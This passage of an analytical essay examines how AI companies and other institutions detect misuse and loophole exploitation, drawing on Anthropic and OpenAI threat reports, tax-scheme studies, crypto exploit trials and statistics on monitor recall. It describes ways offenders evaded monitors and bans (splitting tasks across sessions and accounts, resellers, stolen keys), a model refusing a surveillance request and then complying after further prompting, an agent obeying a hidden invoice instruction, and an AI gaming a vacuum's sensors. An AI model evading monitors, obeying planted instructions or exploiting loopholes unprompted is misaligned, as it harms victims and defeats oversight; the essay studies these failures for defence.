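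The best monitors in the Oxford benchmark recognised about 95% of tasks split into fragments like these, but with all of a task's requests in one conversation. This offender's fragments were in separate sessions, and the accounts belonged to 16 separate organisations on Anthropic's service. A monitor would have to connect the fragments before it could do as well.

In another case, a procurement manager in Moscow used Claude to obtain goods with both civilian and military uses, probably for Russian government and defence customers. The manager asked for price quotes, tender documents and lists of suppliers. Anthropic says such requests are hard to police because they seem "individually mundane".

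But the same manager also had Claude write briefings that openly described the purchases as a way around European trade controls. The account's history made the purpose clear, though a typical request did not. A monitor with access to the briefings could have treated the next request for a quote very differently. Anthropic eventually detected and banned the account, but it doesn't say how many orders had gone through by then.

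Some offenders kept asking after Claude refused. A user with links to China's security services asked for a weekly report on people the state considered troublesome. Claude refused, but after further prompting it produced guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for police control. In a related case, Claude complied over many sessions and no safeguard stopped it.

The same weakness appeared when two Iranian surveillance units used Claude. It refused their explicit requests to profile people but fulfilled many of their requests for surveillance software. The purpose of a request for code is usually less clear than that of a request for a report on a named dissident.

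Bans also have limited effect. After Anthropic discovered the platform behind the virus-research request, it banned the accounts and worked with partners to take down the networks that relayed the traffic. The operator returned within days. Within weeks, it was developing the platform through ordinary consumer subscriptions under new identities and had begun sending other companies' models the prompts that Claude would refuse.

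A consultant used Claude to build Mali's intelligence service a phone surveillance system that covers roughly 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic banned the consultant, but the ban didn't affect the finished system, which runs on the agency's own computers with a different AI model.

### Thousands of accounts at once

Sometimes the fraud targets the AI company itself. In distillation, a developer trains one model on another model's answers. Developers often do this with their own models, but Anthropic forbids outsiders from doing it with Claude, and it offers no commercial access to Claude in China. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

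That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy, honest programmer could easily reach. The prompts could also look ordinary. One kind asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning, which became suspicious only when variations arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and synchronized their requests. Banks use the same kinds of links to find groups of fraudulent accounts.

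The copying continued after it was detected. The companies bought access from resellers, who replaced banned accounts with new ones. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 accounts at a time and mixed the copying with other customers' unrelated requests, which made the pattern harder to find.

In September, Anthropic reported that Alibaba alone had made over 151 million exchanges between May and July, more than nine times the February total for all three companies. Better detection may account for part of the increase. When Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, the traffic quickly moved to a second group of accounts.

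Stronger safeguards on a model can work better than bans. Zhipu, another Chinese company, tried to copy Claude Fable's hacking skills but gave up because the safeguards spoiled its results. This protected Fable but didn't stop Zhipu, which switched to an older Claude model and to a competitor's model, whose safeguards it considered weaker.

These accusations deserve some caution, because Anthropic competes with the companies it names and supports American export controls against China. It says it relied on network addresses, account data and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies that had observed the same behaviour. Outsiders can't check most of this evidence. But whoever was behind the accounts, an organised offender with that many can lose one with little disruption.

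### Are offenders becoming more dangerous?

Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) analyses 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic's scoring system rated 33% of the users as medium risk or higher in the first six months and 56% in the second. Over the full year, two-thirds of the users prepared attacks with AI, for example by writing malware. Only 6.5% used it to move deeper into a network they had already entered, but using AI inside victims' systems became more common over the year.

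Anthropic concludes that AI is making attackers more dangerous. That is plausible, but the rise from 33% to 56% could also come from better detection. Suppose that there are 1,000 serious offenders and 2,000 minor ones in each half of the year:

| | Serious offenders caught | Minor offenders caught | Serious share of those caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 100 (10%) | 200 (10%) | 33% |
| Second half | 250 (25%) | 200 (10%) | 56% |

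In this invented example, the company has become better at finding serious offenders, but the offenders haven't changed. The 832 accounts are also a subset of those banned, chosen because they had enough detail to analyse. Offenders who use AI agents for long attacks probably leave more detail than those who ask a few questions, so this selection could have raised the share as agents became more common.

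The number of attack techniques an offender uses is no longer a good sign of skill, because an AI model can supply the knowledge. The least skilled offenders used about 16 different techniques on average, and the most skilled about 20. Anthropic found that a better sign of danger is whether the offender has built software that lets the model carry out successive stages of an attack with little human help. A monitor can look for such software in a trace, but honest developers also build it around their agents.

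### What one company cannot see

Offenders often divide their work between several AI models. The dating-app studio used Claude for the personas, a small model from another provider to suggest replies for its human workers to send, and an image-editing model for the profile pictures. The image model's provider had little reason to suspect anything, because many legitimate users also want flattering portraits.

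Much of an influence operation may involve no AI. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes a fake research centre that Russian operatives ran in Latin America. Much of what it published seems to have been original work by local staff who did not know whom they were working for. OpenAI could ban the operatives' accounts, but the centre could in principle continue to publish without those accounts.

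A refusal by one model may not stop the offender. OpenAI reports that a user with ties to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the user later had it edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without its help. OpenAI probably learned this only because the user came back.

Resellers make it hard to know who is behind an account. Anthropic investigated one account that passed on requests from more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. A monitor that adds up suspicious acts by account would treat these customers as one person. It might flag a harmless customer because of someone else's requests, or miss a harmful one among the rest.

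Stolen API keys cause a similar problem. An API key is a code that lets software use an AI service at the key owner's expense. When someone steals one, their malicious activity appears under an honest customer's name. One politically motivated hacker attacked European parties and media outlets for a month using only stolen keys. Anomaly detection might flag a change in a customer's use, but a large company's use changes all the time.

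Some services have zero data retention, meaning they keep no record of their customers' prompts and answers. Many honest businesses want this because their prompts contain trade secrets or personal data. A classifier can in principle still block a request as it arrives, but investigators can't go back later to compare it with others. The virus-research platform normally used such a service, and its customers continued to reach Claude that way after the bans. Anthropic argues that AI companies must keep some data to offer advanced biological capabilities safely. That seems right for a small group of risky uses, but requiring it for every business customer would sacrifice a lot of confidentiality.

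Offenders can also avoid AI companies by running open-weight (downloadable) models. OpenAI found that the Chinese police operation did this for part of its work. Better monitoring may push more offenders to use these models, but the companies can't tell from their own data how many do, because those who use only downloaded models never appear in it.

### What tips between companies have achieved

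Companies have partly made up for these gaps by sharing information. OpenAI told Anthropic about an offender who had returned to its service, and Anthropic then found an account that was producing fake grassroots posts about Kenyan politics. The posts hadn't reached any real audience by the time Anthropic removed the account, so the tip probably prevented little immediate harm, but it did cut off the offender's access to a second model.

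*ChatGPT成诈骗工具，OpenAI重拳出击* (2026), a report on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, describes how a tip from WhatsApp led OpenAI to a group of scammers who were probably working in Poipet, a Cambodian border town. They used ChatGPT to invent identities and translate messages for investment, romance and gambling scams. OpenAI banned their accounts and passed information to other companies. It doesn't know the total losses, though some of the scammers mentioned victims who had lost thousands of dollars.

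A messaging service such as WhatsApp can see which accounts contact strangers and which ones people report. An AI company such as OpenAI lacks that information but may have the scammers' drafts and internal reports. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) says that an earlier exchange of information with Meta, WhatsApp's owner, contributed to further investigations and enforcement. It also says that scam centres very often try to start again after a ban, changing some of their behaviour to avoid detection.

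Shared information has therefore clearly helped companies find offenders, but there is little evidence about how much harm it prevents. Anthropic doesn't say whether Apple and Google removed the fake dating apps. It told other AI companies and government authorities about the virus-research platform, but the operator returned anyway. Bans and tips probably delay offenders and cost them money, which might make a small scam unprofitable, but a scam centre with hundreds of victims can more easily afford new accounts.

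### Successes without a detection rate

AI companies almost certainly catch real offenders. Outside evidence supports several of the cases, including an FBI warning about the fake law firms. In July 2026, Microsoft published a report on a method of theft that Anthropic also found while investigating a Russian espionage group that had automated its response to detection. According to Anthropic, Google has published a tracker of distillation attacks, so the problem isn't limited to Claude.

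But none of this shows what share of offenders the companies catch (their recall), because calculating that requires knowing how many they missed. Anthropic says that its cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose them for being notable and new. Ten such cases are consistent with a recall of 90% or of 1%. Anthropic also doesn't report how many customers it banned by mistake, so its precision is unknown too.

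In October 2025, OpenAI said that people used ChatGPT to identify scams millions of times a month, up to three times as often as others used it for scams. These figures imply at least several hundred thousand uses for scams each month. OpenAI doesn't explain how it arrived at its figures, and it's unclear how much of that total came from the networks it described in the same report.

A scam is hard to detect from its wording alone. Someone who pastes a suspicious message into ChatGPT to ask whether it is genuine gives the monitor the same text as the scammer who wrote it. Based on the estimate, if a monitor flagged every conversation containing such a message, up to three in four flags could be on people trying to protect themselves.

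An outside study better shows what a company can miss. *GPTRACKER* (Shen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) examined custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that users set up for a particular purpose and can publish in OpenAI's GPT Store. OpenAI checked them with software and human reviewers, and users could report bad ones. From March to October 2024, Shen and colleagues searched the store every two weeks for the 10,000 most common English words and collected 755,297 custom GPTs. A language model scored them for signs of misuse, and people then reviewed the results.

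Shen and colleagues found 2,051 custom GPTs that broke OpenAI's rules, or about one in 370. The count includes hateful and pornographic GPTs as well as fraudulent ones. These were the easy cases, because the violation was visible in each GPT's name, description or suggested questions. The researchers could not read the hidden instructions that builders give their GPTs, so they would have missed most rule-breaking GPTs that looked harmless.

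A separate check of web addresses supports this. It found 446 custom GPTs that displayed links to malicious websites, many of them for phishing. Some posed as legitimate services such as new trading platforms. Fraudsters have good reason to make their GPTs look respectable, so reviewers who look mainly for forbidden words will probably find more vulgar GPTs than fraudulent ones.

Shen and colleagues reported 1,804 of the rule-breaking GPTs to OpenAI in September 2024. Within two weeks, 1,316 (73%) were gone, the largest such removal in the study's data. OpenAI could evidently act quickly on outside reports. But five builders recreated GPTs that OpenAI had removed, and by November the researchers had 247 new cases to report.

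We can't calculate a detection rate from this study either, because it counts what OpenAI missed but not what OpenAI had already blocked. The companies' own reports cover only what they caught. The study's data is two years old, and OpenAI's review may have improved a great deal since then. The data also covers public GPTs rather than private conversations, where most scammers probably work.

AI companies could measure their own recall better than any outsider. For example, their investigators could review a random sample of accounts that no classifier has flagged. The sample would have to be large, because if one unflagged account in 10,000 is malicious, a review of 30,000 would find only about three. Such a review would also intrude on the privacy of thousands of innocent customers.

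A cheaper way is to hire testers to open accounts and run simulated scams, then count how many the monitors catch and how quickly. The testers could spread a task over several sessions, as the Iranian offender did, or set up a companion app that presents its characters as human. This would measure recall only for the schemes the testers thought of, but a company would learn whether it has fixed the failures it already knows about.

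## Can a monitor recognise the exploitation of a loophole?

Testers who simulate a scam know which of their acts break the AI company's rules, so they know what its monitors should detect. But exploiting a loophole breaks no written rule, so a monitor that only checks acts against the rules will miss it, even if every check is accurate.

### Accepted acts and intended acts

A loophole consists of acts that an automated system accepts but that its designers did not intend it to accept. Real systems also make the opposite error, as when software rejects an honest claim over a misspelt name. A perfect system would accept exactly the acts that its designers intended it to accept.

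In most fraud, the offender disguises an act that the rules exclude. For example, a customer might send a fake photo of mould to get a refund for fresh fruit, which the platform's rules don't allow. Checking the facts can expose this. When someone exploits a loophole, however, the facts are as stated, so a closer check only confirms that the claim meets the rules.

A monitor would need a description of I to recognise such an act directly, and nobody has written one. If designers could have listed every act they wanted to allow, they would have built the list into the software. They never considered many of the possible acts, so they may have had no intention about them. Whether an act fits a designer's intention can also depend on how often it happens, since a designer may accept it once but not a thousand times.

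### Thousands of truthful claims

Suppose an online shop refunds any order that arrives late and lets the customer keep the goods. It pays refunds under $20 without review. A reseller tells an AI agent to make money from this policy. The agent picks goods priced at $19.99 and has them sent to districts where deliveries are nearly always late. In one month it orders 4,000 items, of which 3,600 arrive late, and files a truthful claim for each late one.

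The reseller pays $79,960 for the goods, gets $71,964 back and sells everything for $10 an item. The profit is about $32,000.

A rule-checking monitor confirms that each order exists, came late and cost less than $20. The shop's managers would surely say that they never meant to pay refunds like these. They introduced the refund to make up for the annoyance of waiting, and the reseller was hoping that its orders would come late. But a customer who chooses a $19.99 kettle over a $20.99 one, to get the refund if it comes late, is also taking advantage of the rule. It is hard to say which of the reseller's 3,600 claims was the first to go beyond what the shop intended.

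### Unusual gains

The simplest way to notice the reseller is to track how much money each customer receives, and how fast, instead of examining individual claims. If customers normally get refunds on 3% of their orders, a customer with refunds on 90% stands out, and so does one who has received $71,964 in a month. This is anomaly detection applied to outcomes, and it doesn't require knowing what the designers intended.

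Some of these gains are so large that nobody needs AI to notice them. DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg* describes how Eisenberg took about $110 million from an automated crypto platform in October 2022. In April 2023, two brothers, Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, made $25 million in 12 seconds on Ethereum, a public ledger for crypto transactions, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case*. But noticing a gain afterwards is too late if the system can't reverse the payment, and a transaction on Ethereum is permanent once the network has added it to the ledger.

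Accepted business practices also often produce unusual gains. The traders who lost the $25 million ran bots that scan Ethereum for other people's pending trades and try to profit by trading ahead of them. A monitor that looked for fast, one-sided profits would probably have flagged those bots long before it flagged the brothers.

The shop would have a similar problem with a customer who lives at the end of a mountain road and gets most orders late. Considering the total helps, because that customer may order only ten things a year. But a reseller who settles for a few hundred dollars a month would then look much like a busy honest household.

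### Limits on totals

A shop can also set limits that no honest customer should need to exceed. Suppose it pays each household at most $200 a month in automatic refunds and has an employee review the rest. Ten claims of $19.99 stay under the limit, so 3,600 claims would take 360 households. A reseller who invents those households is lying about who placed the orders, so the limit has turned loophole exploitation into fraud. A monitor can look for the addresses and wallets that the invented customers share.

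A limit on the whole system doesn't depend on identity. If Eisenberg's target, Mango Markets, had capped total loans backed by its own token at $5 million, he could not have borrowed $110 million against it, however many accounts he used. But honest users run into the same limit. If the shop stopped automatic refunds whenever the month's total passed $50,000, the reseller alone could use up the budget in three weeks, and everyone else would have to wait for a review.

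Limits are inexpensive, easy to explain, and effective even when nobody knows how the loophole works. I expect them to prevent more losses than any other method in systems that pay out money automatically. But someone has to identify the right quantity to count, and a patient exploiter can stay under the limit, which for this shop is $199.90.

### Judging the purpose

American courts have long had to decide whether to respect transactions that follow the tax code's wording but serve only to save tax. In the 1920s, Evelyn Gregory set up a company that existed for only a few days so that she could receive the proceeds of some shares at a lower tax rate. An appeals court agreed that people may arrange their affairs to pay as little tax as possible, but ruled against her. The Supreme Court upheld the ruling in *Gregory v. Helvering* in 1935.

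Courts built on such rulings to develop the economic substance test, which Congress wrote into section 7701(o) of the tax code in 2010. Where the test applies, a transaction must meaningfully change the taxpayer's economic position apart from its effect on federal income tax, and the taxpayer must have a substantial purpose for it other than that effect. A taxpayer who fails either part loses the tax benefit and owes a penalty of 20% of the underpaid tax, or 40% if they did not disclose the relevant facts.

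A monitor can apply the same idea to the shop by taking the refunds out of the calculation. Without them, the reseller would have paid $79,960 for goods that sold for $40,000. Nobody would choose that, so the refunds must have been the purpose. The customer on the mountain road also gets a refund nearly every time, but would have wanted the kettle even without one.

This is a good test for the shop, but it can't be used everywhere, because designers often want a benefit to change people's behaviour. Governments offer tax relief on retirement saving, for example, because many people would save less without it. American courts therefore first decide whether the economic substance test is relevant to a transaction, which again depends on what the designers intended.

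A language model could help because it can read material that can't be put into a calculation. The shop could give it the announcement of the refund policy, the managers' emails and the reseller's order history, and have it judge whether the claims serve the policy's purpose. If the shop had advertised "on time or free" as a kind of game, for example, the model might reasonably be more lenient.

There is little direct evidence on how well models recognise the exploitation of a loophole. Language models were unreliable in the trading test by Luo and colleagues, even though the prompt described the kinds of manipulation to look for. A loophole that nobody has described yet should be harder to recognise. Models did much better on the Oxford benchmark, in which users tell the agent what they want.

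The agent's trace would include the reseller's instruction to make money from the refund policy, so the AI company has better evidence of the reseller's purpose than the shop does. But it knows less about what the shop intended. The company would also have to distinguish the reseller from the many people who ask for help getting refunds they are owed.

### Searching for loopholes first

The owner of a set of rules can also use AI to look for loopholes before anyone exploits them. The best-developed project of this kind is Shelter Check, for American tax law. In *OpenAI Cribbed Our Tax Example, But Can GPT-4 Really Do Tax?* (2023), its founders aim to let Congress, courts, researchers and the IRS, the US tax authority, find tax-minimisation schemes before accountants and lawyers do. When the paper appeared, GPT-4 had just given a wrong answer to a tax problem in OpenAI's own demonstration.

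Two years later, *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) tested newer models on 36 known schemes. Most came from the IRS's public list of abusive transactions, and two came from well-known drafting mistakes in the 2017 tax law. Public sources leave out the details, so tax lawyers had to reconstruct the schemes step by step, which took at least nine hours each, or at least 324 hours in all. Many such lawyers charge over $1,000 an hour.

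According to the paper, tax-minimisation schemes cost the US government over $600 billion a year. That figure is a poor guide to the cost of loopholes because it comes from the IRS's estimates of the "tax gap", the tax that people legally owe but don't pay on time. Much of the gap is undeclared income.

An AI system that searches for loopholes needs to reject ideas that don't work. To test whether models can do this, the lawyers also wrote a broken version of each scheme, with one step changed so that it fails. The models judged whether each version was "viable", meaning it has enough legal basis that the taxpayer may avoid penalties, and whether it was "correct", meaning it would hold up in court.

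| Model | Real schemes judged viable | Broken schemes judged viable | Real schemes judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 35 of 36 | 12 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 35 of 36 | 20 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34 of 36 | 14 of 36 | 31 of 36 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 36 of 36 | 31 of 36 | 26 of 36 |

The models recognised nearly all the real schemes but also accepted many broken ones, sometimes by assuming facts they hadn't been given. The first three models judged no broken scheme correct, but this proves little because Blair-Stanek and colleagues had kept rewriting the broken versions until all three models rejected them by that standard.

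False positives matter a lot in a search for loopholes, because most ideas will fail. If an AI system proposed 1,000 schemes and ten of them worked, then at the rates in the table o3 would pass about ten working schemes and 330 failures on to a lawyer, a precision of about 3%. Its precision might be somewhat higher in practice, because the broken schemes in the test were designed to be near misses, and many bad ideas are easier to reject.

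The models were mediocre at building schemes. When they had to fill in a missing step of a known scheme, the best results matched the original step only slightly more than half the time. In another test, two models from 2024 had to devise a whole scheme from the relevant legal texts, the taxpayer's situation and the goal. A tax lawyer judged that 11 of 36 schemes from OpenAI's o1-preview would work, and 7 of 36 from Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

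One of o1-preview's schemes appears to be new. Blair-Stanek and colleagues searched court decisions and IRS documents and found nothing like it. In the scheme, an investment fund takes two opposite positions, so one loses exactly what the other gains. The taxpayer owns most of the fund when it books the loss but much less when it books the gain.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one position loses $100 and the other gains $100, and that the taxpayer's share falls from 90% to 20% between the loss and the gain. The taxpayer then deducts a loss of $90 and reports a gain of only $20, although the fund's losses and gains cancel out. A limit on the fund's total losses would therefore not reveal the scheme. The lawyer judged the scheme against the legal texts in the prompt, and a court might still reject it for lack of economic substance.

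A human expert had to find the new scheme because models were unreliable at grading these proposals. The grades from o3 and Gemini had a rank correlation of 0.48 with the expert's, where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relation. The correlation for Claude Sonnet 4 was only 0.30. It never gave the lowest grade, and it graded half of the schemes more generously than the expert did.

These results come from models released in 2024 and early 2025, and current ones would very probably do better. But the researchers had already picked out the legal texts each scheme depends on. A real search would have to find them among hundreds of thousands of pages.

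Another approach is to translate the law into code. *Can AI expose tax loopholes?* (Fratrič, Holzenberger and Amariles, 2025) describes a prototype in which simulated taxpayers try out sequences of actions that the coded rules allow. An unusually profitable sequence may indicate a loophole. People have to settle arguments about the law's meaning when they write the code, so the search avoids them, but translating even a few sections of tax law takes a lot of work. The method is better suited to the refund shop, whose rules are already software.

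The same search can help people who want to avoid tax. Blair-Stanek and colleagues shared all 36 schemes with IRS researchers but published only five. This is a sensible precaution, but a wealthy taxpayer's advisers can still build their own collection.

### Can institutions keep up?

In *The Coming AI Hackers*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2021) predicted that AI would eventually find loopholes faster than institutions can close them. He starts from the idea that people can hack any system of rules, including markets and legislatures as well as computers. In tax law, he compares loopholes to software vulnerabilities and tax avoidance strategies to the exploits that take advantage of them.

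Until now people have had to find loopholes themselves, which takes time and expertise. In *When AI Becomes the Hacker*, Schneier imagines giving an AI the whole US tax code and telling it to find every way of reducing a tax bill. He suggests it could do in seconds what takes people months. Institutions would still take as long as they do now to repair their rules, and a legislature that needs a year to close one loophole couldn't keep up if AI found a hundred in a week.

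Harvard Magazine's *Prepare for AI Hackers* reports that Schneier worries more about AI that finds loopholes unprompted than about people who tell an AI to find them. His example is a robot vacuum whose AI learned to avoid triggering its bumper sensors instead of avoiding objects. In the shop example, a customer might tell an AI agent only to keep household costs down, and the agent might discover the late-delivery refunds by itself. As with the hidden instruction in the invoice, the customer's requests would look innocent.

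The strongest evidence for the first half of Schneier's prediction is the new tax scheme, which an AI model produced within four years of the essay. The second half is less certain, partly because defenders can use the same tools. Schneier discussed this possibility on the Exponential View podcast episode *The Coming AI Hackers*, and has proposed that ethical hackers help to repair tax law. A legislature could have AI search a bill for loopholes before voting on it, when mistakes are very easy to correct. Such a search might have caught the two mistakes in the 2017 law.

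Another objection is that a program pays out as soon as its conditions are met, whereas a court can reject a tax scheme years later. Many schemes are workable but not legally valid, and their users are counting on never being audited. AI could produce thousands of these schemes without producing one that would survive in court. Still, tax authorities have to find the schemes first, and more schemes would mean a smaller chance of an audit for each.

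Exploiting a legal loophole can also take money, advisers and willing partners, which AI doesn't supply. The new tax scheme requires other investors who will accept taxable gains in the taxpayer's place, whereas the refund scheme needs only an account and some money to buy goods. Schneier's argument is therefore more convincing for systems that pay automatically, though their owners can also fix them much faster. DL News' *Court dispatch* reports that the developers of the software the Peraire-Bueno brothers exploited released a fix within 24 hours of the trades. The courts took more than three years to decide whether the brothers had committed a crime.

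### Cases that divided judges and juries

Eisenberg found that Mango Markets would lend against its own token, MNGO, at whatever the market price was. He traded with himself to push up the price, then used contracts tied to the token as collateral to borrow other users' deposits. He described this as a legal trading strategy, but in 2024 a jury convicted him of commodities fraud, market manipulation and wire fraud (fraud committed by electronic communication).

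In 2025, Judge Arun Subramanian set aside the two commodities convictions and acquitted Eisenberg of wire fraud. Mango had no terms of service, and the judge found no evidence that it required borrowers to promise repayment. Prosecutors argued that by pressing the "borrow" button, Eisenberg had implied that his collateral was valuable. The judge replied that the platform had measured the collateral's value automatically, so Eisenberg had not said anything untrue.

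Prosecutors have appealed the acquittal. In a filing dated 22 December, they argued that "borrow" ordinarily implies an intention to repay, and that the instructions in Mango's user guide were to pay interest and keep accounts healthy until the loan was repaid. They also compared Mango's software to the programs that banks use to approve loans. If nobody can defraud such software by exploiting its design, the acquittal could matter well beyond crypto. The appeal was still undecided in early 2026.

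Even so, the ruling doesn't establish that every action that software accepts is legal. WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025), an analysis by an American law firm, points out that Mango's design was relevant only to what Eisenberg did on Mango. The court judged the alleged manipulation of MNGO's price on other exchanges by its effect on the wider market.

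The Peraire-Bueno case is more complicated. Computers called validators take turns adding blocks of transactions to Ethereum. Most use a program called MEV-Boost, which under its specifications should prevent validators from changing a block. The Peraire-Bueno brothers ran more than a dozen validators. When one got its turn, they offered bait transactions that led three traders' bots to buy about $25 million of crypto that was hard to resell. They then used an invalid signature to make the software reveal the block, and changed their own purchase into a sale to the bots.

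According to Bloomberg Law's *MIT Grad Brothers Fraud Jury Unable to Reach a Verdict* (2025), jurors deliberated for three days without agreeing. At a hearing the following year, Judge Jessica Clarke asked whether the penalty that Ethereum had automatically charged the brothers for the invalid signature worked like a rule. Their lawyer called the penalty only a "disincentive". The prosecutor said that the lack of terms of service did not matter, because nearly every step was meant to trick the bots.

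Clarke acquitted the brothers on 16 November 2026. She found no evidence of a material misrepresentation, meaning a false statement that matters to the outcome, and noted that the trades were not made on a regulated market whose rules forbade them. The brothers had submitted some false data, but *The 12-Second Relay Bug Behind the MIT MEV Acquittal* (Chowdhary, 2026) explains that this data had no effect on how the software behaved, and that the bug would have revealed the block anyway. Clarke said she was not deciding whether the brothers' conduct was "right or moral".

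These cases leave a monitor without a stable ground truth. An engineer who added Eisenberg's trades to a training set in 2024 would have labelled them as fraud. A year later the label would have been wrong, and the appeal could make it correct again. A monitor's verdict would also depend on which documents its builders treated as the rules. Mango's code allowed the loan, but under the user guide it looks more like a broken promise. Under MEV-Boost's specifications, validators shouldn't have been able to change a block, but its code let the brothers do so.

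Both schemes would do badly on a version of the economic substance test. Eisenberg had little reason to trade with himself except to borrow against the inflated price, and the brothers placed their bait only to attract the bots. But the judges were deciding whether the evidence could support a criminal conviction for fraud, which requires deception as well as bad intentions. A taxpayer who fails the test loses a deduction and pays a penalty, whereas someone convicted of wire fraud can go to prison, so it is reasonable for a conviction to require more than a monitor's judgement of purpose.

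### Is a badly written rule fair game?

Some people think it is legitimate to exploit a badly written rule, and that the fault lies with its author, who could have written a better one. Everyone else has only the text to go by. If authors can punish people for violating intentions they never published, they can decide after the fact what was forbidden. This would be especially unfair when the authors are the ones who lost money.

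The crypto think tank Coin Center (2025) argued along these lines in a brief supporting the brothers, objecting to the prosecution's theory that validators commit fraud when they fail to behave as "honest validators". According to DL News, Coin Center called the prosecution an attempt to impose "a novel and alien code of conduct" on the people who run Ethereum and warned that a conviction would discourage participation. The tricked traders were professionals whose own bots exploit other people's pending trades, which makes them less sympathetic victims.

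The argument is weaker when the people who lose had no part in writing the rule. Mango's depositors, for example, had not designed its lending software. Tax loopholes likewise leave other taxpayers to make up the difference or accept fewer public services. And if exploiting any gap is acceptable, rule-writers will respond with longer rules and more checks. The refund shop might stop paying small claims automatically, which would hurt the honest customers it wanted to help.

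I think the shop should refund the orders the reseller has already placed, since it promised refunds for late deliveries and these were late. It could then add the monthly limit and state that refunds are for personal purchases only. After that, a reseller who claimed to be an ordinary household would be making a false statement, and the shop would have a much clearer case.

For this reason, an alert about a possible loophole should go first to whoever can change the rule. That person can do so without proof of anyone's intentions, and a false alert wastes little more than the time it takes to read. The shop needs stronger evidence to close the reseller's account or demand the money back.

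## How can anyone confirm that a flagged act was malicious?

To close an account or demand money back, an investigator has to go beyond the alert and answer four questions.

| Question | Useful evidence | Can a monitor settle it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Did the act happen as recorded? | Payment records, protected logs, returned goods | Often, if the act took place inside the system |
| Who controlled the agent or account? | Payment methods, devices, identity checks, signed requests | Rarely. It can link accounts but seldom name a person |
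| Did the act break a rule? | The rule and the established facts | Yes, if the rule is precise |
| Did someone mean it? | Instructions, messages, conduct after a warning | No |

In the case of the small business whose agent paid a fraudster after reading a hidden instruction in an invoice, the bank's records prove that the money left the account and show that the business's own agent sent it. The fraudster, not the owner, intended the payment and in effect ordered it. Whether the payment broke a rule depends on what the owner had allowed the agent to do.

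Finding out who controlled a flagged account can be hard, because someone else may have written its requests. Anthropic discovered that Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, had passed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude in ten days, through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. A monitor could have correctly flagged those accounts as fraudulent, but an investigator who blamed the people who wrote the requests would have accused customers who thought they were using Kimi.

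Some responses don't require all four answers. A bank can delay a payment on suspicion, and a welfare agency can recover an overpayment without proving that the claimant lied, although a fraud conviction normally requires proof of dishonesty. Anthropic could not tell which organisation was behind an account used to draft specifications for an anti-torpedo weapon, but it banned the account because its rules forbid weapons development by anyone.

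### Evidence that the monitor has not already used

In the earlier bank example, the monitor raised 9,500 true alerts and 99,900 false ones, so each alert had an 8.7% chance of being right. Suppose an investigator learns that the payee's account shares a phone with a known fraudster's, and that such links are 20 times as common among true alerts as among false ones. The odds that the alert is right become 9,500 × 20 to 99,900, or about 1.9 to 1, which is a probability of 66%. If the customer then says they never made the payment, and that answer is 50 times as common among true alerts, the probability rises to 99%.

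This calculation works only if each piece of evidence is new. If the monitor raised the alert because of the shared phone, an investigator who counts the phone again will raise the estimate from 8.7% to 66% without learning anything. The suspect agent's explanation is also poor evidence, since such explanations can sway a monitor.

### Missing, late and wrong labels

If investigators look only at alerts, their labels will omit the fraud the monitor misses. Suppose offenders file 500 refund claims with fake photos and 500 with fake courier numbers, and the monitor flags 450 of the photo claims but only 50 of the courier claims. Even if every verdict is correct, the files will contain nine photo frauds for each courier fraud. The next monitor will learn to concentrate on photos, and the 450 uninvestigated courier frauds will go into its training data as honest claims.

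Late labels can make a monitor look better than it is. A bank often learns of a missed fraud only when the customer reads a statement, and card networks generally allow about four months to dispute a payment. In the bank example, the monitor misses 500 of 10,000 frauds. If customers have reported 100 of those by the end of the first month, the bank will calculate a recall of 9,500 / 9,600, or 99%. The true recall is 95%, but the bank may never find that out because some victims don't notice the fraud or don't report it.

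Some fraud labels are wrong. A customer who regrets a purchase may tell the bank that a thief made it, and investigators make mistakes too. A monitor trained on labels like these will repeat their errors and still appear accurate when tested against them.

Researchers who test monitors on AI agents have similar trouble confirming that an act was malicious. Zhang, Yang and Xu (2026), in *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*, used recorded runs from a benchmark of 356 workplace tasks. Each run had two labels, one from a program that checked the final state of the computer and one from a language model that judged the agent's actions. They kept only the runs that both labels called safe or both called harmful, which left 303 runs from 145 tasks. A language model that reviewed every action caught 81.5% of the harmful runs and flagged 11.8% of the safe ones.

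Dropping the disputed runs was reasonable, because a score against a wrong label is meaningless. But those runs are probably the hardest to judge, so the monitor would likely do worse on the full set. The researchers also left out runs in which the agent tried something harmful and failed, though a fraud investigator would want to know about those attempts.

### Checking payments that nobody flagged

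A bank can estimate how much fraud its monitor misses by investigating a random sample of unflagged payments. Suppose it checks 2,000 and finds 3 frauds, a rate of 0.15%. An estimate based on so few frauds is imprecise, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.03% to 0.44%. If the true rate were below 0.03%, a sample of this size would contain three or more frauds less than 2.5% of the time, and if it were above 0.44%, three or fewer would be just as unlikely.

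The bank has roughly 10 million unflagged payments a month, and its monitor catches 9,500 frauds. The audit therefore implies:

| | Fraud rate among unflagged payments | Missed frauds | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low end | 0.03% | 3,000 | 76% |
| Best estimate | 0.15% | 15,000 | 39% |
| High end | 0.44% | 44,000 | 18% |

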